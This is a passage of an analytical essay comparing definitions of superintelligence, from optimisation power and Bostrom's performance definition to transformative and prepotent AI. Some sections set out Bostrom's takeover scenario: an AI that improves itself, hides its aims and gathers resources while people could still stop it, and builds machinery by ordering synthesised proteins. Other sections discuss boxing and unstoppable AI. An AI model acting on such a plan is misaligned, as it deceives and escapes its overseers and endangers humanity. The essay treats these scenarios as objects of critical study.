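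3. Divide one by that fraction and take the logarithm to base 2.

The result is the agent's optimisation power in bits. An outcome in the best 1/1,024 of the possibilities counts as 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2 to the tenth power. Each additional bit means the agent hit a target half the size. For example, ten different books can be arranged on a shelf in 3,628,800 orders, so someone who wants them in alphabetical order and succeeds has achieved about 22 bits.

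This number compares the agent with chance and, like the Legg-Hutter score, involves no human baseline. Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which excludes a program that is unbeatable at Go but useless elsewhere, however many bits it scores at Go.

Bits are a poor guide to how hard a task is. A commenter on the post compared two tasks that each involve producing ten million binary digits. In the first, all the digits must be the same. Only two sequences qualify, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits, though a child could write the program. In the second, the digits must form a music file that sounds nice. Far more sequences qualify, so success counts as fewer bits, but most of us would find this task much harder.

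Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems easy only because we immediately see a short program that solves it. Someone who had to try sequences at random would find it the harder of the two. He thought human notions of impressiveness should be built on top of optimisation power, using facts about how humans search for solutions. This is a reasonable defence, but it means that we cannot judge from the number of bits alone whether an achievement is superhuman. In *How to measure optimisation power*, a later discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant thought the measure had little practical value and preferred a test developed by Legg.

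### Inventing a goal for an asteroid

A more serious problem is that we can't use the measure without knowing what the agent wants. If we can invent its preferences after seeing the outcome, anything can seem to be a skilled optimiser.

The Earth's surface covers about 510 million square kilometres. If an asteroid hits the Earth and we decide afterwards that it wanted to hit that exact square kilometre, we would credit it with about 29 bits, more than the person who arranged the books. Yudkowsky raises the same difficulty with a coin flipped thirty times. Whatever sequence comes up, we could say that a mind wanted it, and credit that mind with 30 bits.

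He answers that we can claim an agent has preferences only if the claim improves our predictions. We must infer what the agent wants from part of the evidence and use this to predict the rest. The improvement must be large enough to make up for the extra complexity of supposing that there is a mind at all, and there must be no better explanation that leaves out goals. If a coin always lands heads, we can say that it wants to land heads, but we predict just as much by saying that it always does.

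The asteroid fails this test. Astronomers can calculate its path from its position and velocity, and assuming that it wants to reach a certain spot would not improve the calculation. If a spacecraft nudged the asteroid off course, it would not steer back, whereas the friend driving to the airport would correct course. According to Yudkowsky, it is useful to describe something as an optimiser when we can no longer predict its steps in detail after disturbing it but can still predict a narrow range of final outcomes.

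A reader commenting on *Belief in Intelligence* suggested that a falling ball "wants" to minimise its potential energy, and another objected that if gravity counts as an optimisation process, then everything does and the concept is useless. Yudkowsky's test rules out most such cases, because physicists can usually predict the intermediate steps. But the test's result depends on the observer. Yudkowsky accepts that a powerful enough mind might predict a person's behaviour from the regularities of the brain, without mentioning goals. It would be odd to conclude that the person was therefore no longer intelligent. It seems better to treat the test as a rule for when we have evidence of a mind than as an account of what a mind is.

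Lem's scientists could use the test in this way. They could suppose that the ocean steadies the planet's orbit because it prefers a stable one, predict that it will correct the next disturbance, and see whether it does. If it repeatedly did so in ways they could not foresee, they would have good evidence of optimisation. They still would not have shown that it thinks, since Yudkowsky also counts natural selection as an optimisation process. To show intelligence in his sense, they would have to find the ocean succeeding in several unrelated domains.

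### Results that nobody can explain

Some critics of the word "superintelligence" reject the idea of a mind that is both superior and beyond our understanding. They argue that an output nobody could ever explain to humans is noise, not intelligence. In their view, intelligence includes the ability to explain relationships. An expert can explain almost anything to a motivated learner who has enough time, and a mathematician whose proof no colleague can follow has failed to communicate a proof.

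This argument conflates understanding a result with checking it. Yudkowsky imagines showing someone from the eleventh century a sketch of an air conditioner. Without an explanation, they would not recognise it as a way to cool a house, because they wouldn't know the relevant physics. But if somebody built the machine and switched it on, the person from the eleventh century would feel the cold air.

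Examples from mathematics depend less on imagination. Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a computer language, so that a program checks every step. Genewein and colleagues mention hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that AI generated in a single batch, many of them formalised in Lean, and a proposed proof, also formalised, of a conjecture about how far quantum computers can speed up calculations. Once people have made sure that the theorem stated in Lean is the one they meant, they can find out whether a proof is valid without understanding why it works.

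The word "ever" is also a problem for the objection. Suppose a proof has a billion steps, each of which a student could follow. Nobody will ever understand the whole proof, because nobody will live long enough to read it, but no part of it is beyond us. And even if some ideas are beyond us, they aren't necessarily noise, just as a vaccine still protects a dog that will never understand why the vaccine works.

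The critics have a stronger case when nobody can check the result either. A machine might recommend a law whose benefits would arrive in two hundred years, for reasons that no human can follow. We could not then tell profound advice from nonsense, and we would be foolish to call the machine superintelligent because of it. But this is a limit on our evidence, and the advice could still be good.

If the description of case (b) is true, the mind in it is not a superintelligence by either measure. It cannot outscore us on the Legg-Hutter formula, and it does not reach its own goals any better than we could. Our failure to understand it doesn't change that. Real cases are harder because we have no such description. If we can neither set a mind tasks that it cares about nor work out its goals, we should say that we don't know how capable it is. We can change our answer when somebody uses a theory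 of what it wants to predict what it will achieve.

### Reaching a goal and changing the world

Neither measure requires any effect on humanity. In the Legg-Hutter formula, the environment sets the goal through its rewards, and the environments could all be simulations on a computer in a locked room. The sealed system in case (c) could get an extremely high score without anyone noticing. The asteroid in case (d) scores badly because it falls the same way whatever the reward.

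The sealed system is a harder case for optimisation power, which depends on what actually happens. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that a brilliant AI with sensors but no way to act would steer nothing, and so would not count as intelligent. Yudkowsky's post contains a partial answer. If we know a plan's probable consequences and how much the agent values them, we can measure the quality of the plan instead of the outcome, and even a sealed machine can make a good plan.

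Another comment describes the reverse case, a system with enormous effects and a tiny score. Suppose an AI's only goal is that a certain coin not come up heads on its next flip. To make certain, the AI vaporises the coin. It then builds a vast shell of solar collectors around the Sun to power an endless search of the universe, in case it was tricked and the coin still exists. This would presumably end humanity. But the goal had a one in two chance of being met anyway, so the AI's optimisation power is about one bit, the same as that of someone who hopes for tails and gets it.

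## Bostrom's definition by cognitive performance, 1998–2017

The best-known definition of superintelligence uses human ability as its baseline. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) used the word for an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Among the fields he listed were social skills, general wisdom and creativity in science. He made a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. The Legg-Hutter score and optimisation power have no human baseline, so a high result on either would not by itself show that a machine had surpassed people.

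Bostrom later changed the wording. In 2009 he wrote of a general intelligence that "vastly outperforms the best human brains in every significant cognitive domain". In *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the subject to a wide readership, he gave a tentative definition by which any intellect qualifies if it "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

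| | 1998 | 2009 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it is | an intellect | a general intelligence | any intellect |
| By how much | much smarter | vastly outperforms | greatly exceeds |
| Above whom | the best human brains | the best human brains | humans |
| At what | practically every field | every significant cognitive domain | virtually all domains of interest |

Read literally, the 2014 wording sets a lower standard, because a system could greatly exceed most humans and still perform worse than the best. Bostrom probably did not intend this, since he defines much higher levels elsewhere in the book. His "human baseline" is a representative adult with the information sources and technology available in developed countries. His "civilization baseline" is the combined intellectual capability of all humanity, and he reserves "strong superintelligence" for a system vastly above that. Bostrom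 fixes both baselines at roughly their 2014 levels so that a machine does not raise the standard it must meet by helping people think better.

By 2014 Bostrom was also comparing performance instead of smartness. Performance is easier to test, because people who disagree about what "smart" means can still agree that one system proves more theorems than another.

### "Greatly", "virtually all" and "of interest"

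Bostrom does not quantify "greatly". The closest his book comes to a measure is an analogy for one form of superintelligence, which would be at least as superior to us in quality as we are to elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees. Under his definition, a machine that only slightly outperformed the best human at every task would be superhuman but not superintelligent.

The phrase "virtually all" in Bostrom's definition allows a few weaknesses. A machine that surpassed everyone at science, law and persuasion but could not tell whether a soup needed salt would surely still qualify. It is less clear that it would qualify if it could not hold a conversation, although that is also only one domain. Someone has to judge which weaknesses are important, because counting domains won't settle it when people can divide human activity into as many or as few as they like.

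Bostrom does not say who decides which domains are "of interest", but his remark about zebrafish suggests that he means domains that matter to humans. He writes that a zebrafish's intelligence suits its own needs excellently, but that his concern is with "humanly relevant complex cognitive tasks". A machine could therefore meet his definition without being good at what a zebrafish does.

A novelist and a general would list different domains of interest. Bostrom sometimes seems to have the general's list in mind, as when he writes that a system with talents no human has might gain enormously at "strategically relevant tasks". If only those tasks count, the definition picks out whatever is good at gaining power and is hard to distinguish from a definition by effects. If the list includes everything that people value thinking about, a machine could be a formidable strategist and still fail to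 qualify because it wrote poor fiction.

Bostrom's 1998 definition listed general wisdom, but by 2014 he no longer required it. He imagines an organisation that can run most kinds of business and invent most technologies, but neglects some threat to its own existence, grows explosively for a while and then collapses. He would still call it a superintelligence if its abilities were great enough.

Bostrom has never required a superintelligence to be conscious. In a passage of the book that *AI as IA* quotes, he grants that subjective experience might matter greatly for moral questions, but says that his focus is on the "causal antecedents and consequences of superintelligence". So he seems to have chosen a capability definition because he cared about effects. He wanted to pick out the machines that could transform the human world, and he thought that cognitive performance would enable them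 to do it. The definition does not mention this transformation, so he still had to argue that it would follow.

Under Bostrom's definition, a superintelligence could have a humanlike mind. He expects most AIs to be "extremely alien", with different architectures, strengths and goals from ours, but he also discusses whole brain emulation, in which engineers would scan a human brain in fine detail and run a model of it on a computer, ideally preserving the person's memory and personality. If the emulation ran fast enough, it would be a superintelligence, yet a friend of that person could still follow its thoughts with a transcript and plenty of time.

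### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

The fast emulation is an example of speed superintelligence, which does what a human intellect does but much faster. Vinge called much the same thing weak superhumanity. At ten thousand times human speed, the emulation would live through a year in about 53 minutes of our time, and a cup that took half a second to fall to the floor would seem to take well over an hour. *Superintelligence 5*, a summary for an online reading group, mentions Bostrom's suggestion that such a mind might cope with the slowness of the outside world by being very tiny or virtual.

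*Collective superintelligence*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects whose joint performance across many very general domains "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". Bostrom's example is MegaEarth, a planet with our communication technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a genius of the calibre of Newton or Einstein, a planet of seven billion people will often have none, but MegaEarth will have about 700,000 at once.

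A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* doubted that genius increases with population in this way. Europe had Newton in 1700, when its population was under 200 million. The world now has perhaps a thousand times as many trained composers as in Mozart's day, but not a thousand times as many of his calibre. By the commenter's count, significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about as much. The commenter blamed the way science is organised, arguing that a field can absorb only a small part of what its members discover.

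Another reader, who had worked on graphene, replied that the early discoveries were easier. The first experimenters attached a few wires to a sheet of graphene, but within some years their successors had to stack flawless layers of it and then destroy whatever the stack rested on. If problems do get harder in this way, MegaEarth's extra scientists would still help, though each would achieve less, whereas if total scientific output does not depend on the number of scientists, MegaEarth would be no more inventive than Earth.

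Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". Bostrom admits that this idea is murky and explains it partly through abilities that some people lack. People with congenital amusia, for example, cannot hum or recognise a simple tune, though they perform normally in most other respects. He suggests that there may be other talents that all humans lack, and that a mind with these talents would gain enormously even if it had no more computing power than ours. More people may not make up for a missing talent. Bostrom doubts that an office building full of hack writers could produce the equal of *In Search of Lost Time*, which was written by one person.

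Bostrom thinks that quality superintelligence would in some vague sense be the most capable form, because some problems can't be broken into steps that people can solve and check separately. But any of the three forms could eventually build the others, so he says that they have equal "indirect reach". Humans have the same indirect reach if we can eventually build a superintelligence of any kind. A definition by performance should therefore count only what a system can do directly, because otherwise humanity would already qualify as superintelligent.

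### From cognitive performance to power

Bostrom argues from human history that superintelligence would transform the world. In a short 2009 essay, also called *Superintelligence*, he attributed our dominant position to our brains rather than our muscles or teeth, and suggested that brainpower was arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops. In the book he adds that the fate of gorillas now depends more on us than on the gorillas themselves, and that our fate would similarly depend on a machine superintelligence.

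He then identifies six strategically relevant tasks: improving one's own intelligence, planning towards distant goals, manipulating people, hacking into computers, developing technology, and earning money by intellectual work. A system that excels at one of these has what he calls a cognitive superpower, and a full superintelligence would have all six. They could give it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete domination of the world. His takeover scenario goes roughly as follows:

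1. An AI becomes good enough at AI research to improve itself.
2. It improves quickly and acquires the other superpowers before any rival catches up.
3. While people could still stop it, it hides its aims and gathers resources.
4. Once it is strong enough to succeed without secrecy, it acts openly.

The book gives an example of how a machine without a body might do this. The machine learns to design proteins and emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make them to order. It then pays or persuades somebody to mix the products, which assemble themselves into machinery under its control.

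Only the superpowers follow from the definition, and then only if all six tasks are among the domains of interest. Step 2 requires a premise about speed. Bostrom treats the growth of a system's intelligence as a ratio:

dI/dt = D/R

Here I is the system's intelligence, D is the skilled design effort spent improving it, and R is its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. Suppose the system does its own design work, so that D rises in proportion to I. If R stays constant, intelligence doubles at regular intervals. If R also rises in proportion to I, because each gain makes the next one harder, intelligence grows linearly. Both possibilities are consistent with the definition.

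The programmer Maciej Cegłowski mocked this line of thought in a talk also called *Superintelligence*, which lists the premises and says that anyone who accepts them all must conclude that disaster will follow. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) defended the premise about self-improvement in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). It argued that the returns on thinking about how to think better are much higher for computers than for people, who have little ability to improve how they learn. This is plausible, but it does not show how quickly the returns would diminish.

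Even if improvement is fast, a project gains a decisive advantage only if its lead is long enough. A project six months ahead of its rivals would reach superintelligence without close competitors if the move from human level took a week, but not if it took thirty years.

Another premise is that better thinking leads quickly to results. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) calls the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds back progress "thinkism". Living cells take days or months to respond to an experiment, and physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Kelly is right that the need for experiments would limit how fast science advances, though he accepts that AI would still speed it up significantly. His objection is weaker against the takeover scenario, because hacking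 and persuasion don't require such experiments. MIRI makes the related point that physical force also depends on thinking, since designing a rifle and aiming it are both cognitive tasks.

The system must also have goals that power would help it achieve, and people must fail to contain it. Bostrom argues separately that resources and self-preservation would be useful for almost any goal, and that methods of control might fail against a much more intelligent system. Someone could reject all these premises and still accept his definition of superintelligence.

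### The Go program and the sealed system

The Go program in case (a) fails the definition because it is superior in one domain and useless in the rest. *AI as IA* counts Deep Blue and AlphaZero, a Google program that plays Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level, among Bostrom's "domain-specific" superintelligences. Despite the name, a domain-specific superintelligence is not a superintelligence in the main sense.

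The effects of a narrow system depend greatly on the domain in which it excels. A program that excels only at Go will only play Go. Bostrom thinks that an AI below human level in most respects, but with a special talent for coding and AI research, might under some conditions improve itself until it became radically superintelligent. Before it began to improve itself, the AI would not be a superintelligence under his definition, and neither is the Go program.

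The sealed system of case (c) meets the definition, regardless of its access to the world, provided that it is greatly better than humans. Bostrom needs access to be irrelevant because one of the control methods he examines is "boxing", or confining a superintelligence so that it can affect the world only in limited ways. If cutting a system's connections stopped it from being a superintelligence, it would make no sense to ask whether people could safely box one. The sealed system has the skills for all six superpowers, but whether it could gain a decisive strategic advantage depends on the box and on the people who read its output.

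### Whether "smarter than humans" means anything

Kelly's more basic objection is that intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human could do, but most of its other mental abilities are weaker than ours. Kelly expects AIs to be similarly mixed. He suggests calling them "artificial aliens" and says their main benefit will come from thinking differently from us.

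Bostrom's definition doesn't need a single scale of intelligence, since a mind that is ahead of us in every domain ranks higher however anyone weights the domains. Kelly's complaint is fair when applied to diagrams that show intelligence as a single rising line, including one in Bostrom's book. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* quotes Muehlhauser's definition of superhuman intelligence, which also compares individual skills and requires an agent to be at least as good as humans at just about every skill we use to achieve our goals. Kelly evidently understands the idea, because he predicts that AIs will exceed us in many dimensions but that no single AI will be better than us at everything we do.

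Kelly bases the prediction on trade-offs, arguing that engineers cannot optimise every dimension at once, so a general-purpose mind will not outperform specialised ones. But Bostrom's definition requires a machine to outperform people, not specialised machines. A modern phone takes worse photographs than a professional camera, yet it outperforms a cupboard of household equipment from 1985. Whether an AI could likewise outperform people across the full range of human abilities is an empirical question. In 2025, GPT-5 scored full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories, the kind of unevenness Kelly expected. An AI with uneven abilities could still surpass people in all of them if the weakest improved enough.

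Part of Kelly's objection still holds. If a system is ahead in only "virtually all" domains, somebody has to weigh the domains to decide whether the exceptions are minor. Judging whether it is "greatly" ahead also requires a way to measure the gap within each domain, and nobody has one for wisdom or social skill.

In *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, the writer Venkatesh Rao objects to the term "general intelligence" itself. He grants that it may point to something real, but thinks it is so poorly defined that arguments using it are nonsense. In his view, people take a measure that makes sense in one game, such as how many moves ahead a Go program can calculate, extend it upwards, and call the result superintelligence. By that reasoning, he says, a printed bus timetable that runs for a thousand moves before repeating is smarter than anyone who cannot memorise it.

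The timetable is a good answer to anyone who infers general superiority from success at Go, but it does not undermine Bostrom's definition, because a timetable outperforms people at almost nothing. Rao also insists that talk of superintelligence is meaningless unless there is something it is like to be the system. He doubts that this is true of models trained on text and images from the internet, though he is willing to allow it for AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. Bostrom deliberately left open whether a superintelligence has subjective experience, and a machine could perform equally well with or without it.

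A reader of Rao's essay made this point by describing AIs in robot bodies that understand what is going on, invent things and change their plans when the plans fail. The reader asked whether Rao thought that nobody would ever build them, that they would not want to crush humanity, or that they could not do it. None of these questions depends on what "general intelligence" means.

### Corporations and societies

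Kelly observes that machines as a class already beat humans at every physical task, though no single machine does. People as a class have a similar advantage over any one person, and some writers conclude that superintelligence is nothing new. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, told an audience at Harvard in November 2025 that it has existed for thousands of years. Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* reports that his examples were corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, all of which have "capabilities that humans do not have on their own". In Japan's Kaizen system, factory workers received carefully chosen information about the whole production process, which helped them improve their own steps without having to know everything about making a car. DeWitt, in *The other superintelligence*, cannot think of a reasonable definition of "intelligent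 agent" that would exclude a human collective.

Bostrom rejected this idea in 1998. He wrote that companies and the scientific community can do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and in many fields they perform much worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". *Superintelligence 5* adds that organisations think slowly. If somebody steals chewing gum from a Target shop, an employee can react as quickly as anyone else, but the company decided on its staff and procedures months or years earlier.

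The blogger Scott Alexander gave another reason in "Things That Are Not Superintelligences" (2015). A group can do more work than one person without being able to solve a problem that is beyond all of its members. A chess team of ordinary eight-year-olds would not beat a grandmaster, however many children joined. His "Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers" (2018) nevertheless classes corporations and future superintelligences together as non-human optimisers, which relentlessly pursue a goal such as money and ignore the complexity of what humans value.

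A simple model shows why it matters whether a problem is beyond everyone's ability or only very hard. If each of *n* people has an independent chance *p* of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For four people with a 30% chance each, this is 76%. For a million people with a one-in-a-million chance each, it is about 63%. But if *p* is zero, the group's chance is zero at any size.

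The model leaves out cooperation, which is the main purpose of an organisation. The corporation in case (e) can design its airliner because people build on one another's partial results. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* describes a 2010 experiment by Woolley and colleagues in which groups solved visual puzzles, negotiated and played draughts against a computer. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at others, and their success had more to do with how well the members coordinated than with their average or highest intelligence.

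Weyl is right that organisations have abilities their members lack. But as Bostrom said, those abilities are uneven, since corporations do not write better novels than the best novelist. Alexander is also right that some abilities do not appear no matter how many people join an organisation.

Bostrom's later idea of collective superintelligence complicates Alexander's reply. Bostrom calls MegaEarth a superintelligence, although it contains only ordinary humans and might never solve a problem that was beyond all of them. In 1998 he said the scientific community did not qualify, giving the example that nobody could have a real-time conversation with it, but the same is true of MegaEarth. It is doubtful that MegaEarth even meets his general definition of 2014, unless a whole civilisation can count as an "intellect".

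Today's corporations fall short of Bostrom's collective form of superintelligence only in degree. A corporation does not vastly outstrip other corporations, let alone the scientific community. Nothing that exists now can vastly outstrip every current cognitive system, since it would have to outstrip itself. Modern civilisation would probably qualify if the baseline were a band of hunters 20,000 years ago, and Weyl's claim is most nearly true in this sense. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* also concludes that corporations are superintelligent only in a limited sense, closest to Bostrom's collective form.

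The corporation in case (e) is therefore not a superintelligence by any of Bostrom's definitions, but a vastly larger and better coordinated one could be. He thinks that if its members became tightly enough integrated, they might eventually form a single mind and become a quality superintelligence.

In the video *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation?* (transcript on LessWrong), Robert Miles describes two conclusions people draw from this comparison. Some conclude that corporations need much tighter control, and others that misaligned superintelligences can't be very dangerous, since corporations have helped to make humanity far richer with fairly minor side effects. The reassuring conclusion is weak because a corporation acts through employees who think at human speed and can refuse an order, warn the newspapers or resign, while a quality superintelligence running on a computer might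 not need any employees.

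## Definitions by effects on the world, 2016–2022

Bostrom defined superintelligence by cognitive performance and argued separately that it would transform the world. From 2016, several writers on AI risk defined "transformative AI" and "prepotent AI" by the transformation itself and left open what sort of machine would cause it. They used these terms partly to avoid relying on the idea of superintelligence. Their definitions are useful models for defining superintelligence by its effects.

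### Transformative AI

Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) explains the thinking behind a plan by Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation he helped to lead, to make the risks of advanced AI a priority. He wanted a definition that would help him decide which causes to fund, and he judged a cause partly by how many people it affects and how deeply. He considered the agricultural and industrial revolutions the most significant developments in history, and believed they had permanently changed the nature of civilisation. He therefore defined transformative AI, "roughly and conceptually", as AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution".

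Karnofsky admitted that this leaves a great deal to judgement, so he added a more detailed definition. AI meets it by fitting at least one of these descriptions:

1. It could do everything that human scientists do, without their help, in developing another technology that ultimately becomes "widely credited" as the main driver of such a transition.
2. It could perform, unaided and at a cost similar to that of human workers, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or earned over half of the world's wages.
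3. It is a technology centred on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, and is itself the main driver of such a transition.

The second description is a capability definition that weights tasks by how many people do them or how much those people earn, and it mentions no effect on the world. Karnofsky included it because he thought AI with these abilities would probably transform the economy, but he noted that neither of his definitions strictly implies the other. If every government banned a system that could do most jobs, the system would meet the detailed definition without transforming the economy.

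He thought anything that met Bostrom's definition of superintelligence would probably also be transformative, but that AI could be transformative while lacking many human abilities. For example, a system that could read the scientific literature, propose hypotheses and design experiments might speed up science as much as the Scientific Revolution did, yet be very bad at most other work. He wanted his definition to include such systems because their benefits and risks might differ from those of a superintelligence. He gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, partly because he saw many ways to build it without reproducing most of what a human brain does.

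"Transformative" also has a weaker everyday sense, and Open Philanthropy later published a note to clarify the "extremely large magnitude" of what it meant. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *ETAI White Paper* (2024) attributes to Karnofsky a definition in which the transition occurs "over a much shorter time period" than the earlier revolutions, but his 2016 wording has no such condition. He mentions that AI might transform the economy quickly, but a transition that took about a century, as the industrial revolution in Britain did, could still qualify.

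### Growth ten times faster

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, included speed in the definition of transformative AI. In 2020 she drafted a report that forecast when transformative AI might arrive by estimating how much computation it would take to train. *Grokking Bioanchors*, Epoch AI's summary of the draft, quotes her definition of a "transformative model", which is a single AI model that, with many copies running at once, would affect "the world's trajectory" at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did.

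Cotra measured the impact by economic growth. She told Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an episode of his podcast, that AI is transformative if it makes growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, by her colleague Davidson (2021), gives her criterion as growth of about 20–30% a year in gross world product, the total value of what the world produces. When Cotra posted the *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that her numbers were still in flux and that the conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's institutional view.

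Filan suggested that a definition by impact might be too vague about what the computer program actually does. Cotra replied that the vagueness was deliberate, because people would otherwise debate whether the AI would be one unified program, or ask "what if it can't love?" She wanted to point at the possible impact on the world "while being intentionally agnostic about everything else". She conceded that the definition lacked concreteness, and for her forecast she imagined a "virtual human" that could do whatever a human worker can do remotely, about as well, as cheaply and as quickly. She thought this would be enough to transform the economy but slightly more than was necessary, since a transformative model might be superhuman at some things, have gaps elsewhere and be somewhat less capable than a person overall.

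The comparison with earlier revolutions can be measured in economic growth. In Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Cotra says the economy has changed its mode of growth a couple of times, from hunting to farming and then to industry. An AI-based economy might be the next mode.

Karnofsky and Cotra later used a looser wording with no growth figure. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky defined transformative AI as "AI powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future". He focused on what he called PASTA, AI systems that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. PASTA is a capability, so Karnofsky was by then using the effect to explain why the AI would matter and the capability to forecast when it would arrive. Cotra (2022),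 in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, used the same wording about a qualitatively different future and added that it would come through "an explosion in science and technology R&D".

### Why speed matters

If output grows by a fraction *g* each year, it doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. Depending on *g*, that doubling can take a generation or less than three years.

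| Annual growth | Years to double | Years to grow tenfold | Growth over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23.4 | 78 | 13% |
| 5% | 14.2 | 47 | 22% |
| 20% | 3.8 | 13 | 107% |
| 30% | 2.6 | 9 | 186% |

Suppose that each doubling of the economy makes half of all existing jobs obsolete and creates as many new ones. If people work for 40 years, about one worker in 40 retires each year. At 3% annual growth, about 59% of the people in the old jobs would retire before the economy doubled, and the rest would have two decades to retrain, so the new jobs could be filled mostly by hiring young people. At 30%, only about 7% would retire by then, and the other 93% would have to find new work at roughly the same time.

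Institutions have the same problem. If the economy grows 3% a year, a law that takes a parliament four years to draft, pass and enforce will govern an economy 13% larger than the one that prompted it, or nearly three times as large if growth is 30%.

Earlier technologies took longer to spread. According to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, the first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as the main source of mechanical power in the American economy until 1920. Electric lighting and the personal computer each took 30 years to reach half of households.

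How much warning people get also depends on how suddenly growth speeds up. Davidson's later *Takeoff speeds report* describes a test from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who calls the transition slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. In a slow transition, people would have several years of moderately transformative AI before the extreme kind. Davidson prefers to measure how long growth takes to rise from 5%, by which point "crazy stuff is happening", to 20%, when he expects people to be struggling to keep up.

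Each of these thresholds depends on the society as well as the machine, so a speed that overwhelmed one society might be manageable for another. If our imaginary parliament could make and enforce a law in four months, the economy would grow by only 9% in that time even at the 30% annual rate, which is less than it now grows in four years.

The phrase "ten times faster" also depends on how fast the economy was growing before. Davidson reports that annual world growth first passed 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The growth we regard as normal would have been transformative under Cotra's criterion in 1400. A fixed figure such as 30% avoids this problem, but how much growth a given machine produces still depends on its surroundings. The *Takeoff speeds report* therefore distinguishes the speed at which AI capabilities improve from the speed at which their impact grows. Regulation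 or equipment shortages could delay the impact of very capable systems for decades.

The cause of the growth also matters. An economy that falls from 100 to 70 in a war and recovers to 95 the next year has grown by 36% without going through a new industrial revolution. *Explosive growth from AI automation (2023)* excludes such recoveries by requiring output to exceed 130% of its previous maximum. Showing that AI caused the growth still requires a separate argument.

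### Prepotent AI

A growth criterion could miss the outcome that many of these writers feared most. The *Takeoff speeds report* describes an extreme case in which regulation prevents AI from having almost any economic impact until a misaligned system suddenly disempowers humanity by force. World output would look normal until then, and economists might not survive to measure it afterwards.

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, made the loss of control part of their definition. An AI system or technology is prepotent, relative to humanity, if deploying it would transform our habitat in a manner "at least as impactful as humanity and unstoppable to humanity". The definition has two conditions:

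- **Impact.** The effects would be at least as significant as everything humanity has done to the Earth so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions.
- **Unstoppability.** Once somebody has deployed the system, "no concurrently existing collective of humans would have the ability to reverse or stop" the transformation, even if all its members suddenly agreed that they should. Merely changing what form the transformation takes does not count as stopping it.

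The first condition corresponds roughly to transformative AI, so prepotent AI is transformative AI that people could not stop. The clause about sudden agreement matters because people often fail to stop things they could stop. A harmful system that a billion people kept using for profit or out of distrust for one another would not be prepotent as long as they could still switch it off together. Critch and Krueger point out that humanity could even go extinct this way, without ever losing the ability to save itself.

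They did not start from superintelligence, though they accept that it could probably be built and would plausibly be enough to threaten human survival. They think an AI could threaten human survival without all the abilities Bostrom lists, and that his argument for superintelligence being unstoppable seems to assume something like a rational agent. They looked instead for "minimum viable existential risks", and they describe three capabilities that might each make an AI prepotent: doing science and engineering better than all the world's top professionals together, being socially skilled enough to persuade nations to give up control of their resources, and replicating itself too fast for civilisation to intervene.

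The third capability requires the least thinking by the AI. A virus can destroy a large animal as a side effect of copying itself. It has to get past the immune system, but it need not be more intelligent than the animal in any general sense. Similarly, a prepotent AI need not be able to outthink humanity as a whole, an ability that is part of the later idea of overwhelming superintelligence. It also need not seek what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, since the definition does not require it to seek anything.

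The mathematician Norbert Wiener had a similar concern in 1960. Critch and Krueger quote his discussion of machines that people cannot interfere with because their action is "so fast and irrevocable". One of Wiener's examples was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Without being especially intelligent, the factory could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier.

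The definition does not require the transformation to be bad, since people might survive it and might still be able to steer its effects. Critch and Krueger argue separately that most such transformations would kill us, because people need breathable air, drinkable water and a narrow range of temperatures, while engineers can already build machines that work under the ocean or on Mars. This argument resembles Bostrom's from capability to power, but starts from the transformation.

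### Grades of transformation

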